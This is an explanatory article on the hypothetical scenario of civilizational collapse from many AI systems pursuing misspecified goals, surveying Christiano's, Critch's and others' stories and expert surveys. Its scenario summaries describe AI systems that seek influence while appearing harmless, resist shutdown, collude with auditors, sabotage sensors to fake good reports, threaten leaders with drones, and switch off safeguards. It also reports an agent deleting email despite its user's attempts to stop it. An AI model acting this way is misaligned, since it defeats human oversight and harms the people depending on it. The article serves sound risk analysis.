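# Civilizational collapse from many AI systems pursuing misspecified goals

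## What the scenario claims

Civilizational collapse from many AI systems pursuing misspecified goals is a hypothetical catastrophe in which companies and governments hand lending, insurance, supply, policing and administration to many AI systems. Each system's objective leaves out something people need, or measures it badly. The systems do well by their own measures while the economy and the institutions around them get worse and eventually stop working, without any single AI seizing power. AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch wrote the best-known versions, Christiano in *What failure looks like* (2019) and Critch in stories about automated companies.

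A hypothetical coastal region shows the mechanism on a small scale. A bank's AI system has a target for loan defaults. An insurer's system has a target for claims as a share of premiums, and a building supplier's system must fill its orders while holding as little stock as possible. The regulator's system monitors whether insurers are solvent and how many customers complain. One year the insurer's system stops insuring old houses near the shore, which improves its ratio. The bank's system lends only against insured houses, so it stops lending on those streets, and defaults fall. Fewer sales lead to fewer renovations, so the supplier's system closes the local depot. The regulator's system finds solvent insurers and few complaints, since people without a policy have no claim to complain about. All four systems do better on their targets than they did a year earlier, but the region has become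 less able to rebuild after a storm, an ability none of them measures.

Parts of this chain already exist in Florida, where the cause is hurricanes rather than AI. *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) describes how some insurers went bankrupt and others left the state after the storms of 2004 and 2005. American banks usually require property insurance before they lend on a house, so a buyer who can't get insurance may not get a mortgage. Real estate made up 22% of Florida's output in 2018, and property taxes brought in about 30% of local governments' tax revenue. Florida has not collapsed, so the example shows only that trouble in one of these markets can spread to the others.

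### The basic terms

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. It works through a task over several steps, and it can place an order, move money or cancel a policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) likewise distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act directly on their environment and on the systems they connect to. The distinction is blurry, and little here depends on it. The bank example above would also work with a credit model that only produces a score, provided the bank follows the score automatically.

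A system's "objective" can mean what developers train or instruct it to achieve, or what its behaviour in fact aims at, and the two can differ. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, illustrates the difference with human evolution. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people try to maximise their number of descendants. In the coastal region, the two kinds of objective coincide, as each system does what its owner set it to do.

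A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for people's actual goal. The number of reported crimes is a proxy for safety, and a police force can lower it by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. A misspecified, or leaky, objective omits or mismeasures something people care about, so a system can pursue it well and still produce a result nobody wanted.

Christiano's 2018 definition calls a system intent-aligned when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is the operator. This is narrower than it sounds, because such a system can still misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect. For example, a system that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned if it bought them because it thought the operator wanted apples.

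Under this definition, the insurer's system in the coastal region may be perfectly intent-aligned, because the insurer wanted a better ratio and got one. The harm to homeowners and the town was an externality, an effect on others that does not enter the actor's own objective. A leak can therefore arise between what the operator wants and what the system pursues, or between what the operator wants and what everybody else needs, and the two call for different remedies. Christiano's 2019 essay presents its stories as what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that aligning each agent with its own principal, the person or group it acts for, does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

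### What "jointly" means

Many AI systems can jointly cause a collapse in three different ways. The first is by acting in parallel. For example, a thousand lenders' systems might all reject the same kind of borrower because they use the same measure of default risk. The systems don't respond to one another, and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each refusal.

The systems may also affect one another, as when the insurer's withdrawal changes what the bank's system does next. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models are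 old, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to fade as AI gets better at communicating. But the experiment shows how a failure can arise entirely from interaction, since each model followed a sound rule and an inspector who examined either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

In the strongest sense of "coordination", the systems exchange messages and settle on a plan, for instance to keep premiums high or to hide losses from the regulator.

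The collapse scenario requires many AI systems to act in parallel and influence one another, but it does not require them to share a plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) likewise assumes no plan in a related scenario, in which people lose their influence over society "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. This makes the collapse scenario easier to believe in one respect, since nobody has to explain how thousands of rival systems would agree on a plan. However, uncoordinated errors may push in many different directions, so proponents have to explain why they would not cancel out.

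### How it differs from takeover, misuse and software failure

The scenario of many misspecified systems is a narrow version of what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the accumulative hypothesis. On this hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The scenario is narrower because Kasirzadeh also counts deliberate attacks among the disruptions. She contrasts this hypothesis with the decisive hypothesis, the general form of the more familiar scenario in which one very capable system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

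The two catastrophes also involve different kinds of damage. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares an AI that seeks power with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the cleanup as such an AI would. The insurer's system in the coastal region is like the contamination, because nothing in it works to stop people from rebuilding. The basic scenario does not involve influence-seeking, meaning behaviour that expands a system's own control over resources or decisions whatever its assigned task. Such behaviour could well appear in that world, though, and make matters much worse.

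In this scenario, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI can have this result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition of loss of control, under which "one or more" general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This definition can cover many systems, but the coastal region would not meet it for a long time. Each of the four organisations could switch off its system at any time, but none has a reason to.

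If ten thousand firms run copies of the same model, whether they count as one AI or ten thousand depends on whose goals the copies serve. Copies that work on separate tasks for separate owners count as many systems, even though they share defects and may fail at the same time. If the copies instead worked together towards a single goal of their own, that would amount to a takeover by a single AI, regardless of how many machines it ran on.

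Deliberate misuse differs in that a person wants the harm, or at least orders the act that causes it. *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a page by AI Impacts, describes a case close to the boundary. A pesticide maker uses AI to look for pesticides that work better, and competition favours products whose harms are also harder to trace back to the seller. If a manager asked for untraceable harm, that is misuse. But if the manager asked only for the highest profit after legal costs, the search may arrive at the same chemical even though nobody asked for untraceable harm, and the case belongs to the scenario. An outsider could find it very hard to tell which had happened.

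In the scenario, AI systems competently pursue objectives that conflict with what people want. This differs from an ordinary software failure, in which a program does not do what its makers meant it to do, as when an insurer's system misreads a postcode and cancels the wrong policies. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, a lending model that performed well for years might approve a mass of loans that borrowers cannot repay during a housing slump unlike anything in its training data. Hammond and colleagues distinguish failures of incompetence from failures that arise when agents pursue their objectives competently. They add that better AI should reduce confusion among agents with the same goal, but may worsen outcomes where the agents' objectives conflict with the result people want. By the same reasoning, the lending model's failure was mostly incompetence if a more capable model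 with the same objective would have done less damage, and its objective was at fault if the more capable model would have done more.

### Collapse, disempowerment and extinction

Writers on AI catastrophe often move between three outcomes that are worth keeping apart.

- Collapse is a large, lasting loss of the functions that keep a civilization's population alive and organised.
- Disempowerment is people's loss of the ability to steer their society.
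- Extinction is the death of every human being.

Steel and colleagues count a loss of basic functions as collapse only if it affects most of the population and is hard to reverse, so a three-day power cut after a storm does not qualify. Recovery from such a collapse may still be possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term "irreversible civilizational collapse" for cases in which people permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable future.

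Disempowerment can happen without collapse, so an argument that AI will weaken human control does not by itself show that food supplies and other basic systems will fail. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which people keep considerable wealth while the economy shifts towards ends that have little to do with them, though they also think disempowerment could lead to extinction. Christiano's story about measurable goals, usually cited as a leading example of the collapse scenario, also ends in disempowerment, and people in it do get richer for a while.

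### The argument in five premises

Laid out as an argument, the scenario runs as follows.

1. Objectives leak: they omit or mismeasure things that people need, and stronger optimisation widens the gap between the measure and the goal.
2. Organisations use these flawed systems widely and keep them in use.
3. The errors of the many systems add up or amplify one another instead of cancelling.
4. People do not correct the errors in time.
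5. The damage is deep enough for collapse.

Conclusion: many AI systems, with none of them dominant and none of them aiming at harm, together bring about the collapse of a civilization.

The conclusion needs all five. Carlsmith sets out a different argument, about power-seeking AI, in the same form, with six premises and a rough probability for each, given the ones before it. The product came to about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070, a figure Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in 2022. For five premises the rule is

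P(conclusion) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4),

where the bar means "given that". Here P(conclusion) is the probability that collapse comes about by this route; other routes would need their own sums. Somebody who gave every factor 80% would end at about 33%, and somebody who gave every factor 50% would end at about 3%. These are illustrations and not estimates. They show how quickly moderate doubt accumulates over five steps.

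The word "given" matters because the five premises may be connected. The competition that keeps a flawed system in use may also make it hard to correct, so anyone who accepts the premise about use should think failure to correct more likely than before. Treating the premises as unrelated would make the conclusion look less probable than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki still insist that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. A well-documented case of a misspecified objective doesn't show whether the resulting damage could bring down a civilization.

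A critic needs to refute only one premise. One might deny that objectives stay misspecified, because a system that tries to do what its operator wants will also ask when an instruction is unclear. Christiano's 2018 essay describes an assistant that decides whether to check with its operator about the apples and oranges. Checking would help with the operator's own oversights, but it would help the coastal town only if the insurer cared about the town.

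Organisations might keep unreliable systems away from important work. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues report that uncertainty about reliability and security has become a barrier to adopting agents, but also that deployment rose sharply in 2025 and kept its momentum into 2026. Errors also might not accumulate. AI Impacts points out that AI could improve relations among competing parties as well as worsen them. Better information about who is ahead, for example, can reduce the incentive to race. Lenders with differently built models would turn away different borrowers, so a person refused by one bank could go to another. If errors did not accumulate but the scenario's other premises held, there would be many local harms but no general crisis.

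Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, directly attacks the premise about correction, objecting that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, and that the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People strike, vote, sue and riot, and history gives little reason to think they would stop. The objection has force, but it is slightly unfair to Kulveit et al., who explicitly ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue, perhaps wrongly, that companies with growing economic power would use it to shape policy and public opinion, and so weaken the response.

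Finally, a critic can grant that objectives are misspecified, that flawed systems spread, that their errors accumulate and that correction comes late, and still deny that the result is collapse. AI Impacts raises this doubt about destructive competition in general. It says that AI might well make such competition worse, but not obviously on a scale that threatens humanity, and that its contributors know of no case with so bad an outcome. Even on the critic's view, insurance, credit and public administration would work badly for most people over a long period, though most people would still have food.

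## The main published scenarios

The best-known scenarios of failure involving many AI systems mostly end in disempowerment or extinction, and collapse appears in them as a stage along the way or in a brief aside. They are still relevant to collapse because they describe how misspecified objectives could damage a society that no single AI controls. They differ in what the objectives leave out, how the systems affect one another, what the outcome is, and whether any system seeks power.

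### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* contains two stories set in one world where companies and governments have handed much of their work to machine learning. Part I begins with a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many messages on Bob and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder to improve by trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked. Christiano argues that machine learning will make this difference matter more, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for achieving any goal whose results can be measured. He draws the same contrast between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources.

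In the story, institutions pursue proxies that slowly diverge from their goals. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for the value they deliver to customers, but eventually raise it mainly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures and coercing citizens. Lawmakers optimise legislation to appear to address real problems, which eventually means making those problems harder to see. Even investors who want their profits to do some good end up surrounded by advisers who convince them, falsely, that the money has had an effect.

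For a while people repair the damage by improving a proxy or banning a particular abuse. As the systems grow more complicated, the repairs become too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that work to machine learning too, and it needs its own measurable target. Eventually millions of systems pursuing simple goals resist any large reform. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Looking prosperous is one of the measured goals, so the usual indicators give little warning, and educated people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong.

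In this scenario, human influence shrinks without any final event. By the time humanity spreads through the stars, its present values are one fairly weak force among many. Christiano calls this going out with a whimper. The scenario doesn't require an AI that seeks power for its own sake, but the systems do plan and persuade, and they would have to be very capable to out-argue a whole society.

### Systems that seek influence

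Part II adds an AI that seeks influence. Developers train a system by trying out many versions and keeping those that score well. A version that seeks influence will also score well, because systems that score well get deployed and trusted. Christiano does not know how often this would happen. He worries that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. He is somewhat reassured that training changes systems gradually, so a system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

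Screening for the problem is difficult because, if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Early on, the influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company runs off with money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists when officials try to shut it down. People understand the danger in general terms, but prevention is expensive. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see the medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

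Society eventually depends on these systems so heavily that it could not recover from a correlated failure, in which many of them fail together from a shared cause. An influence-seeking system that once gained by behaving well may then gain more from its position after a breakdown. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems respond badly to the local shock and make it worse. The larger disturbance exposes other systems to conditions unlike their training, so they start failing too, and frightened people also make mistakes.

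One reader of the essay objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, which should give them a reason to police one another. This is a good objection to the scenario's account of deliberate harm, but a weaker one to its account of accidental harm, because a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions is not calculating what it stands to lose.

Much of the cascade could happen without any influence-seeking, and Christiano accepts that its immediate effects may look like any other breakdown of a complex system. He thinks the difference comes afterwards, when people have to rebuild among capable influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of. Without those systems, Part II would be very close to the basic collapse scenario, with severe destruction and some chance of recovery. He also describes a quieter version in which military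 leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. He does not insist on the details, and warns that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

### The argument over robot armies

The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the essay's wording misled readers into thinking that nobody in these stories uses force. If AI systems end up able to override human objections, he argued, they must control or create military power that even a united humanity could not defeat. As evidence that readers were misled, he cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which described Part I as a story of human irrelevance and Part II as a breakdown after which persuasive machines go on giving people advice.

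Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state, that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, and that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II. He considered control of the military a central example of "influence", but accepted that the word probably gave readers the wrong idea. He also called Part I misleading in one respect, because the period it describes could be brief, and a takeover by robots might follow within something like a year.

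He still had reasons for leaving the armies in the background. He thought systems trained to produce results that look acceptable on video would probably avoid killing people, so the problems in Part I involve facts too complicated for humans to follow. He also thought that by the time a robot army could defeat a united humanity, people would already have lost control in some easier way. Emphasizing the army would make unity and stability look like a solution, when they would only delay the loss of control.

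*What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (Pace, 2020) leaves open whether Part I involves force. If the measure is that security cameras show no deaths, they may show none because nobody is dying or because the machines are feeding them a false picture.

Shulman also thought the intermediate scenarios were unstable, an objection that matters more for the collapse argument than his first. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly all control. A long decline under leaky objectives lies between these extremes, so anyone who expects one has to explain why it would last. The decline might not need to last long, though, if the damage came quickly enough.

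In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano discussed takeover explicitly. He thought the most likely catastrophe would begin only after AI systems ran warehouses and investment firms, wrote most code and did most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If all of them then tried for some reason to disempower humanity, he thought they would quite likely succeed. Even in his optimistic futures, he thought the systems could probably take over but would not try. He was therefore concerned with whether a great many systems could go wrong at the same time.

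### The production web

Andrew Critch's stories start from trade between companies, and no system in them sets out to gain influence. Version 1a in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) begins when technology companies sell managers software that analyses a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff, and some companies even automate the chief executive's job. Companies that hold back fall behind their competitors, so nearly every industry adopts the software.

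The most automated companies are in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, and they find it quickest to deal with one another. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a network that Critch calls the production web, which needs no input from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the human workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

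Each company's objective is, loosely, to maximise production in its own sector. The software's actual objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practice during the early boom. Nothing in those parameters protects the conditions people need to live. This is hard to notice at first because the companies sell people many goods at very low prices.

Supervision fails step by step. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors no useful paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Lawsuits fail because competition law tests for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for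 basic needs. The companies, which no longer need to please anyone, gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans cannot survive.

Critch credits the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander as an influence. Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) asks who perpetuates a system that everybody hates. In 2016 he also coined the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually stops reflecting human values.

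Critch then varies the details. In version 1b, software for engineers comes first and automated management follows. In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract production web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose significance. Some people ask governments to shut the web down, but that would require a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. All three versions end in extinction. Critch concludes that competitive pressure drives the outcome, whichever companies or institutions carry out the individual steps, and he calls this kind of process "robust agent-agnostic".

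The early steps are easy to believe because they only require firms to want lower costs. The ending requires more than that, and Critch does not explain how software for raising output comes to defend its factories against the public. The most likely explanation is that a factory produces more if nobody can close it, so a strong enough drive for production favours self-protection. But a system that protects itself in this way has begun to seek influence in the ordinary sense, even though nobody trained it to and power is not part of its objective. The production web therefore probably involves power-seeking by the end, although it starts without it.

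The scenario also requires the companies to keep expanding for years while they destroy their former customers' farmland and water, and it requires those people to fail to stop them. Version 1c at least gives a reason for that failure, since shutting the web down would endanger everyone who depends on it to live.

### A faster economy and a flash war

Version 1d compresses the same plot into little more than a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a currency called GasCoin and releases free software that bargains in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and hold money without a human manager. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. The DAOs look for profitable partnerships between companies, arrange them by email and take a share of the gains.

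The DAOs find that better bargaining earns more GasCoin, so they buy computing power and start their own AI research. Around day 90, some of them run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to make deals. By day 150, the DAOs do business with almost every major company.

One rich DAO then hires about 100,000 carpenters, roughly a tenth of the world's supply, to work with robots on free solar-powered homes. The project reaches 10,000 houses a day, and 100,000 by the end of the first year. Homeowners who might push for regulation because house prices are falling receive free cars and yachts. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear-armed state to disarm, partly by threatening some of the leaders with lethal drones.

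Three DAOs finally start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, the number of factories would multiply by six every day, turning one into about 60 million in ten days. The DAOs agree to divide the planet into three sectors rather than fight over it, and humanity dies as in the slower versions.

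Critch takes no position on how fast such a story could happen in reality. The fast version makes the role of force much plainer, with drones threatening heads of state and factories preparing for a possible war between DAOs. It also shows rival systems reaching a deal, which the basic collapse scenario does not need. The systems still maximise production and exchange, with no term for human survival.

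In the flash war scenario, two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, the systems automatically launch a full retaliation. In the other, people monitor the output and have public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. A system then malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The strategy treats a reported attack, which is only a proxy, as a real one.

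Critch accepts that one could call this an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. He adds that a false alarm could not kill everyone if the two countries had not chosen to answer threats with threats. In his second version, putting a person between the detector and the weapons does not help, because the person has promised to believe the detector. Neither system seeks power, but the war is a borderline case of the collapse scenario because it takes only one faulty machine and a policy that humans chose.

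### Reports that stay good

Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), came out shortly after Critch's, and he describes the two as similar in many ways. Christiano's story is about outer alignment, the problem of whether training rewards the right objective. He assumes that a separate problem, whether systems adopt the objective they are trained on, turns out to be surprisingly small.

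The story opens with a boom in which machine learning runs factories, shipping and construction, and automated investors pay for more of all three. At first, people can mostly understand what is happening. Then the factory designs and investment arguments become too complicated to follow, so people judge them by results. They know that the products sell, the accounts grow, and the cities come through the war games safely.

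In one early failure, a financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it so that nothing seems wrong. Engineers fix each problem by extending what they measure. Systems take a large penalty if anyone later discovers that they committed fraud. Satellites check the messages from the city, other systems audit the auditors, and a hundred extra cameras watch every camera that might be tampered with.

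These corrections work for quite a long time. When drones can rob and kidnap people without anyone knowing who sent them, new rules and surveillance make the attacks traceable. States sign treaties against the worst offences. People can see that nobody is dying, but they no longer understand how the rules or treaties work, because other AI systems maintain them. Shutting everything down is still possible for a while, but a country that did it alone would become militarily irrelevant.

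The warnings gradually become meaningless. Some auditing systems always report that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't explain it in terms people understand. Inspectors take a factory apart and find huge numbers of machines whose purpose they can't work out. They can only find out whether the factory makes household goods or weapons by asking another system, and by now all the systems share the single aim of ensuring that nobody ever reports trouble.

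In the end the machines sabotage the measurements. They plant security flaws in sensors, cut communications, and destroy sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They also seize data centres, replace the training records with images that show everything going perfectly, and stop or kill humans who try to intervene. Every report now shows a perfect world, even though people are dead or powerless.

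The misspecification is narrow and very natural. People wanted a world without hidden disasters, but they rewarded the systems when no disasters were reported. These goals match as long as people can improve the sensors faster than the systems learn to get around them. The systems eventually seize control, but only because controlling the reports is the surest way to keep them good.

Christiano did not expect events to go like this. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder than he thought likely, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. These percentiles measure how far the assumptions lie from his expectations, not how likely the ending is, and multiplying them wouldn't give that probability either, because hard alignment and a bad outcome tend to occur together. He also acknowledged that some researchers would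 find this particular failure very implausible, because they expect AI systems to develop unintended goals of their own well before they tamper with every sensor to produce good reports.

His story takes about three years from the first strange developments to the end, within a range of three to thirty years. He thought a slower pace would make it significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

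### Messier scenarios

The passage that comes closest to describing collapse is an aside after Christiano's 2021 story. He says he is a bit sceptical that society would be as competent and unified as it is in the story, and he imagines a family of stories in which everything is a mess much earlier. In these, people yell at each other, AI systems commit fraud and steal everywhere, and the mechanisms for correcting this break down as civilization collapses. He thought the idea worth developing but did not develop it in that story.

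In the aside, AI systems overwhelm the courts, auditors and police, whereas in the main story correction works so well that only a perfect deception can defeat it. The systems in the aside therefore don't have to fool every sensor, and a victim may know who robbed them. The weakness of this scenario is that visible fraud gives everybody a reason to act, and a company whose agents steal from customers should lose those customers. The systems would have to spread faster than the losses drive people away from them, and Christiano does not discuss whether they would.

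Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research used to expect a scenario like the one in Christiano's 2019 essay, but with deceptive AI systems appearing much earlier. His *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes what he now considers the median way for a catastrophe to happen, though not the outcome he expects overall. In this scenario, developers align AI well enough to gain a large strategic advantage from it, but they have no reliable method for aligning the far more capable systems that come next. At least three companies are within six months of one another. Ordinary agents regularly make mistakes, some of which lose money or kill people. Some agents also try to switch off the safeguards that slow them down. People keep using them because the benefits clearly outweigh the harms on average.

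Hobbhahn estimates that the next stage lasts between six months and three years. During it, five dangers grow at once: war between countries, mass harm by a malicious group or state, seizure of power by a single company, seizure of power by a single country, and an AI that nobody controls. He compares the situation to a powder keg, and in his scenario at least one part explodes even though every government and company has acted plausibly given its incentives and time pressure. He finds the scenario unsatisfying because he can't say which danger comes first or what to prepare for.

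Of Hobbhahn's five dangers, only the uncontrolled AI starts from a machine's goals. The other four start from people who use AI, so the story gives little support to the idea that misspecified goals combine to cause a collapse. It is more relevant to why people keep using flawed systems, since in his account no single failure is ever bad enough to justify stopping.

According to Ihor Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), most published stories are about whether a very capable AI could beat a reasonably competent civilization. Kendiukhov asks instead whether a moderately capable AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilization that responds badly to new technology. He thinks Christiano's 2019 essay and Critch's stories begin to approach this question but don't focus on it.

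His evidence is a series of embarrassing incidents. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the reward signal, so a model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A director of alignment at Meta connected an agent to her email, and it deleted messages despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. Both incidents are good evidence of carelessness, but people noticed them and they did little lasting harm.

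Kendiukhov wants people to study futures that are equally undignified. A ministry orders a laboratory to turn off its safety filters because they hurt industry. A company leaves out a known alignment technique because it would raise costs by 2%. People openly help a misaligned AI because they like its goals or expect to profit. In one example, slightly superhuman AI systems work with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus and partly document the project in public, but nobody with the power to stop it pays attention. These systems may have plainly bad goals, so many of the examples differ from the collapse scenario, in which nobody aims at harm.

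A commenter under Kendiukhov's essay sketched a scenario much closer to this kind of collapse. Bots become good at hacking but not at writing secure code. Scams, viruses and faulty software make the internet almost unusable, and rumours spread that bad AI output has got into the latest chip designs. People go back to paper. Chip production mostly stops, and AI development stops with it. Criminals presumably run some of the bots, so the scenario includes misuse, but no AI takes over and no human planned the result. Unlike the better-known stories, it raises the possibility that a collapse might destroy the industry that AI systems depend on, leaving survivors with a ruined economy but no AI systems to fight.

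### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | What is misspecified | How the systems interact | How it ends | Does an AI seek power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily measured goals (2019, Part I) | Profit, complaints and approval stand in for value, safety and good law | In parallel; together they resist reform | Gradual disempowerment, no final event | Not for its own sake |
| Influence-seekers (2019, Part II) | Training rewards good performance, which influence-seekers also deliver | Failures spread from system to system during a shock | Breakdown, then permanent loss of control | Yes |
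| Production web, 1a to 1c (2021) | Production, with no term for what humans need | Trade and competition | Extinction as resources run out | Not at first; later the companies defend their facilities |
| Fast production web, 1d (2021) | Production and exchange | Trade, and a bargain to divide the planet | Extinction | In effect, as a means to production |
| Flash war (2021) | A reported attack stands in for a real one | Each side threatens the other | Extinction in a war | No |
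| Good reports (2021) | Absence of reported trouble stands in for absence of trouble | Systems audit and police one another | Subverted sensors; people dead or powerless | Yes, to control the reports |
| Fraud and theft (2021 aside) | Not stated | Many frauds overwhelm correction | Collapse | Not stated |
| Powder keg (2025) | Slightly wrong goals, among many other problems | Races between companies and between states | One of five catastrophes | In one of the five |
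| Low competence (2026) | Varies; some goals are openly bad | Varies; people often help | Varies | In some versions |

### How likely researchers think the scenarios are

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) is the only survey that asks directly about any of these scenarios. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent it to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020 and received 75 replies. It asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. The options were the scenarios in each of the two parts of Christiano's 2019 essay, a single superintelligent system that takes over, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

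The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. Researchers rated easily measured goals about as likely as the classic takeover by one machine, which had received far more study. These percentages are the probability of each scenario if a catastrophe occurs. A researcher who put the total risk of catastrophe at 10%, and assigned an eighth of it to Part I, would give Part I about a 1.25% chance.

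Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios no more than 10% each. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points. It would have been about 28 if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

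Another limitation of the survey for the collapse scenario is that it asked only about existential catastrophes. Clarke and colleagues defined Part I as a permanent loss of some human influence over the future. A respondent who expected misspecified objectives to wreck the economy for forty years, and the economy then to recover, could not record that view. Critch's production web and Christiano's second story had not yet been published, so a respondent with similar ideas would have had to put them under "other scenarios". Most of the alternatives that respondents described there had no public write-up.

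Later surveys do not show which scenarios experts find most plausible, and Field (2025) remarks in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that such data are lacking. Field's survey asked 111 AI experts about their general attitudes. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Only about a tenth of those invited took part.

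*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds in late 2025. They placed competitive dynamics, which drive Critch's stories, among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm within five years. They also gave 18 of the 24 risks studied a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual.

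Those are high numbers, but the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause that much financial loss. An expert could expect such a loss from competition between AI companies and still think civilizational collapse very unlikely.

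## How an incomplete objective goes wrong under optimisation

The first premise is that objectives are incomplete and that stronger optimisation makes the consequences worse. The first part is hard to dispute. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's objective with a contract between people. Contracts routinely leave gaps, partly because some promises cost too much to enforce, and the paper concludes that perfect objectives are routinely unattainable too.

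An incomplete measure can still be useful. Someone who buys a step counter and walks more will probably become healthier, even though the counter doesn't measure sleep or diet. The premise therefore depends on when pursuing a measure harder goes from helping to doing harm, which can be studied in a single system with one objective.

### Four ways a measure can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect, now called Goodhart's law.

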